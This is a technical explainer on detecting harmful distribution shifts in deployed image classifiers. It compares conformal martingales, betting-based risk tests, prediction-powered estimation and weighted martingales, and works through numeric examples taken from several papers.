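An alarm can be correct but of little use if the images have changed in a way that barely affects the model's accuracy. The guarantees on ARL and PFA cover only alarms on unchanged streams, so a monitor with a PFA of 1% may raise an alarm after every harmless shift and still be working as designed.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas, gives a simple example with two classes of points that form round Gaussian clouds, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with centres four units apart. The share of class 1 then falls from 70% to 30%. The best classifier for the old mix misclassifies 2.1% of points before the shift and 3.0% after it, an increase few operators would act on. Yet the shift is easy to detect. A score that identifies the class almost perfectly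 gives evidence of about 0.34 per point, so a test that used both known distributions could raise an alarm after about 14 points with a PFA of 1%.

### Why a martingale can stay flat while accuracy falls

It is worse when the model fails and no alarm sounds. Podkopaev and Ramdas moved the centres to two units apart, so that the clouds overlap, and used the best classifier for a mix with 25% of class 1. If that share rises to 75%, the error rate goes from 12.7% to 26.0%. Most of their conformal test martingales missed this change when it came early, even after 100 points from the old mix. The score used the true labels, so the martingales had direct information about the classifier's mistakes.

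When the share was 75% from the first observation, the martingales did not grow, because such a stream is exchangeable. For the same reason, a monitor that a hospital installs a week after replacing its scanner will miss the change, unless the reference set comes from the old scanner.

In two further simulations, the share of class 1 rose slowly, from 10% to 45% in a drift that the paper calls benign and from 50% to 85% in one that it calls harmful. The martingales behaved similarly on both, which the paper presents as evidence that they do not distinguish harmful drift from benign drift. A simpler explanation is that the two changes are about equally large, since the error rate rises by 9.3 percentage points in each stream. The streams differ in their average error, which is about 13% in the first and 24% in the second, compared with 12.7% before deployment. These martingales had no reference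 set from before deployment, so they had no information about that difference in level.

A labelled reference set would fix this comparison, but an alarm still would not necessarily mean that the model is failing, because a martingale that bets in both directions also grows when the model's errors become rarer.

### Testing the error rate itself

The alternative is to test whether the model's risk exceeds a tolerated level. Risk is the average loss, which equals the error rate if each mistake has a loss of 1 and each correct answer has a loss of 0. A false alarm is then an alarm on a stream where the risk never exceeded the tolerated level, even if the distribution of images shifted.

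Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a gambler again. Let $z_i$ be the loss on image $i$ and $r$ the tolerated risk. The gambler chooses a stake $\lambda_i$ between 0 and $1/r$ before learning the loss, and the wealth after $t$ labelled images is

$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-r)\big).$$

If the expected loss given the past is never above $r$, the wealth cannot grow on average, and an alarm at $1/\alpha$ keeps the PFA at or below $\alpha$. For example, if the tolerated error rate $r$ is 10% and the stake is 1.11, a wrong prediction doubles the wealth and a correct one reduces it by 11%. At a true error rate of 20%, the log-wealth then grows by an average of 0.044 per labelled image, so the wealth takes about 104 labelled images to go from 1 to 100. At a true error rate of 15%, this takes about 380 images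 even with the best stake.

Labels make this slow in practice. If someone labels one frame in 100 from a camera with 20 frames a second, 104 labels take almost nine minutes of video. If the labels arrive a week late, the alarm comes just over a week after the shift. The test can process late labels in batches without losing its guarantee, but this doesn't shorten the delay. The labelled images also have to be a random sample. If a radiologist checks only difficult scans, the test measures the risk only on those scans.

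Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence bounds instead of a single wealth process. They compute an upper bound on the old risk from labelled images collected before deployment, and a lower bound on the new risk that holds at all times simultaneously. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance. With 1,000 labelled source images, the upper bound is about 2.5 percentage points above the true risk. If the old error rate is 12.7% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the new error rate typically has to exceed about 20% before the test can detect the increase.

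They tested this on a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with the alarm set to detect a 10% increase in error. The three corruptions were motion blur, a zigzag line across the digit, and moving the digit within the frame. Only moving the digit was consistently harmful, although it arguably looks the mildest to a person. They also monitored a classifier that outputs a set of candidate labels, using CIFAR-10 photographs with three densities of fog. Only the densest fog consistently made the sets miss the correct label substantially more often. If every visible corruption had raised an alarm, most of the alarms would have been for corruptions that were not consistently harmful.

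### Risk monitors also suffer from quiet periods

For streams that keep drifting, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average risk since deployment. After a long period of low error, this average rises slowly when the model gets worse. If the error rate is 5% for 1,000 labelled images and then jumps to 20%, the average does not pass 10% until 500 more labels have come in.

Timans and colleagues test the current risk instead. Their gambler stakes nothing while the estimated error rate is below $r$, so the wealth doesn't shrink during a quiet period. But an estimate based on the whole history would keep the stake at zero for the next 500 images in the example, so they recommend a sliding window. With a window of the last 50 losses, the average estimate would pass 10% after about 17 bad images. They warn that short windows increase the chance of false alarms. The PFA bound holds if the window only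 sets the stake, because the bets remain fair. But if the wealth is also a product over the last 50 images, Ville's inequality no longer applies, because old losses drop out of the product.

One experiment mixed pictures of house numbers into CIFAR-10 photographs, raising their share by five percentage points every 200 images. The monitored risk was the error rate of a rule that flags unfamiliar images. The tolerated risk was 10%, and so was the target probability of false alarm. A plain running average followed the true risk well but raised too many false alarms. The betting method met its false-alarm target but took longer to respond. Another experiment trained a land-use classifier on the first 11 years of a 16-year collection of satellite photographs and monitored it on the last five. The classifier's risk fell slightly in the second monitored year, then rose steeply. The betting method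 had the shortest delays of the methods with a false-alarm guarantee.

The guarantee allows dependent images, such as video frames, but it requires the expected loss to stay below $r$ *given the past*. If a model has just misread a road sign in five consecutive frames, it will probably misread the sixth, so the condition fails even on a camera whose overall error rate is acceptable. At a stake of 1.11, six consecutive errors multiply the wealth by 64.

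### Making a few labels go further

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's error rate from a few true labels and many labels guessed by a second model, using the true labels to correct the bias in the guesses. Suppose that the guessed labels imply an error rate of 18% on the unlabelled images. On the labelled images they imply 17%, but the true labels give 22%. The guesses therefore understate the error rate by 5 points, and the corrected estimate is 23%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the second model is.

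The estimate is less noisy when the second model guesses the losses well. With 15 unlabelled images for each labelled one and the best weighting, the paper's formula gives a 60% reduction in variance if the correlation between true and guessed losses is 0.8, but only 23% if it is 0.5.

The image test used CIFAR-10 photographs with gradually increasing noise. Each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and a much deeper network predicted the labels. The average risk since the start exceeded the tolerated level at about step 600.

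| Monitor | Alarm (step) | Steps after the risk passed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| True and guessed labels | 760 | 160 |
| True labels only | 800 | 200 |
| No labels during deployment | none during the run | |

The guesses shortened the delay by a fifth. In a version with a squared loss, where the guesses came from the monitored model itself, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790. These gains are modest, and the target probability of false alarm was 25%, which is far too high for most uses. Part of the delay probably came from the slow drift and from averaging over the whole past, and better estimates cannot shorten that part. The monitor without labels also depends on assumptions about the model's confidence that are hard to check after a shift.

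### Tolerating mild shifts and diagnosing the rest

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, keep the conformal martingale but change what counts as ordinary. They give each reference image a weight equal to how much more common such images have become,

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{density of }x\text{ among new images}}{\text{density of }x\text{ among reference images}},$$

and calculate the p-value from the weighted images. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reference frames show night scenes, and that night now makes up half of the stream. Each night frame then has a weight of 5 and each day frame a weight of 0.56. If 50 night frames and nine day frames have higher scores than a new image, its p-value rises from about 0.06 to about 0.26. The extra night driving no longer looks like evidence of failure.

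In this example, weighting leaves the 1,000 reference frames with about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. If the new images include snow, which is absent from the reference set, no weights can make the reference set represent the snowy images.

The method runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs, scoring each by its distance to its nearest neighbour, and starts the weighting when it crosses a threshold. The weighted one scores the model's errors, so it needs labels. Together they give a rough diagnosis:

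| Input-only martingale | Weighted martingale | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a shift | No alarm | Mild input shift that the weights can absorb |
| Detects a shift | Alarm | Input shift too large for the weights |
| Detects nothing | Alarm | The correct labels for similar inputs have changed |

The last row depends on the input-only martingale being sensitive enough. If its score misses a change in the images, an operator could wrongly conclude that the labels have changed. A neural network estimates the weights, so a weighted alarm may mean only that those estimates are poor.

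Prinster and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with brightened images. At the lowest severity, with over half of the stream clean, the ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm but the weighted one did not. The weighted martingale reacted at severity 3 with 40% clean images, but it raised an alarm only at severity 5 with 30%. The curves are averages over just five runs. Severity and the share of clean images also changed together, so the test does not show which of the two changes the weights failed to correct for.

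The same paper also reports that testing risk directly can take longer to raise an alarm. On three tabular datasets where the relation between inputs and labels changed, the weighted martingale raised an alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations, while a risk test by Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537, 603 and 803. Both had a PFA target of 1%. Part of the difference is probably because the risk test recorded only whether a prediction interval missed the true value, while the martingale ranked the size of each error. None of these datasets contained images, and both methods used labels.

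Versions 1 to 4 of the paper omitted a condition from the main theorem. The corrected theorem allows the next observation to depend on which observations came before, but not on their order. Independent images after a single input shift meet this condition, so the correction doesn't affect the paper's experiments. Video violates it because the next frame resembles the latest one more than earlier ones.

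### When the model adapts to the shift

A monitor can also guide updates to the model. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, rank the entropy of a classifier's output against entropies from ordinary images and bet on whether the ranks are too high or too low. They then use the bets to update the classifier as it runs, without labels. Suppose that an image's entropy is higher than 80% of the ordinary values but typical of recent images. The ideal version of the method sets the image's target entropy to the median of the ordinary values, and a small training step moves the entropy of the classifier's output towards that target.

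Earlier methods trained the classifier only to be more confident. In a two-class example, Bar and colleagues show that this can make a good classifier give the same answer for every input, even if nothing has shifted. Entropy matching left that classifier almost unchanged when there was no shift and largely restored its accuracy after one. They report that it often beats the earlier methods on ImageNet-C and other image benchmarks. The method assumes that the shift does not alter how labels depend on the underlying scene. It could also do harm if the new images are more ambiguous, since the classifier would learn to be as confident about them as it was about the old ones.

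Adaptation can also hide errors from the monitor. Once the entropies match the old ones again, the wealth stops growing, even if the predictions are wrong. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar loop in time-series forecasting. The adaptive model absorbed a sustained change within one forecast horizon, while the errors of the original, frozen model stayed high and could still be used to detect the change. The adaptive model was also less accurate than the frozen one in 29 of 30 comparisons under realistic feedback.

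False alarms were a separate problem. Consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values, and in a simulation this overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Neighbouring video frames have a similar effect. If an image model adapts, it seems sensible to monitor the scores of a frozen copy as well as its own.

### The case for monitoring images anyway

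An input monitor uses every frame as soon as it arrives. If a shift moves an image score by half a standard deviation, a test designed for that exact shift needs about 37 independent frames, or less than two seconds, to accumulate enough evidence for an alarm at a 1% PFA. The risk test with one label per 100 frames needed almost nine minutes to detect a doubled error rate, even with immediate labels.

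An input monitor can also warn of a failure in advance if the images change before the harm begins. In Luo and colleagues' aircraft taxiing test, the alarm came 68 minutes before a camera-based controller started running off the runway. A risk monitor could not have warned that early because there were no failures yet to count. When a shift is sudden and harmful from the first image, the input monitor's only advantage is faster detection.

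An input monitor cannot detect failures that leave the images unchanged. If a hospital revises its criteria for calling a nodule suspicious, for example, the scans look the same but some of the model's answers become wrong.

After an input alarm, an operator can have a random sample of new images labelled and start a risk test on them. The test starts with a wealth of 1, so it has no losses from a quiet period to recover. In a clinic with 100 scans a day and a tolerated error rate of 10%, labelling every scan would reveal an error rate of 20% in about a day and one of 15% in about four days. The clinic would still need to label a few random scans every week when there is no alarm, because a change in the criteria would never trigger an input alarm.
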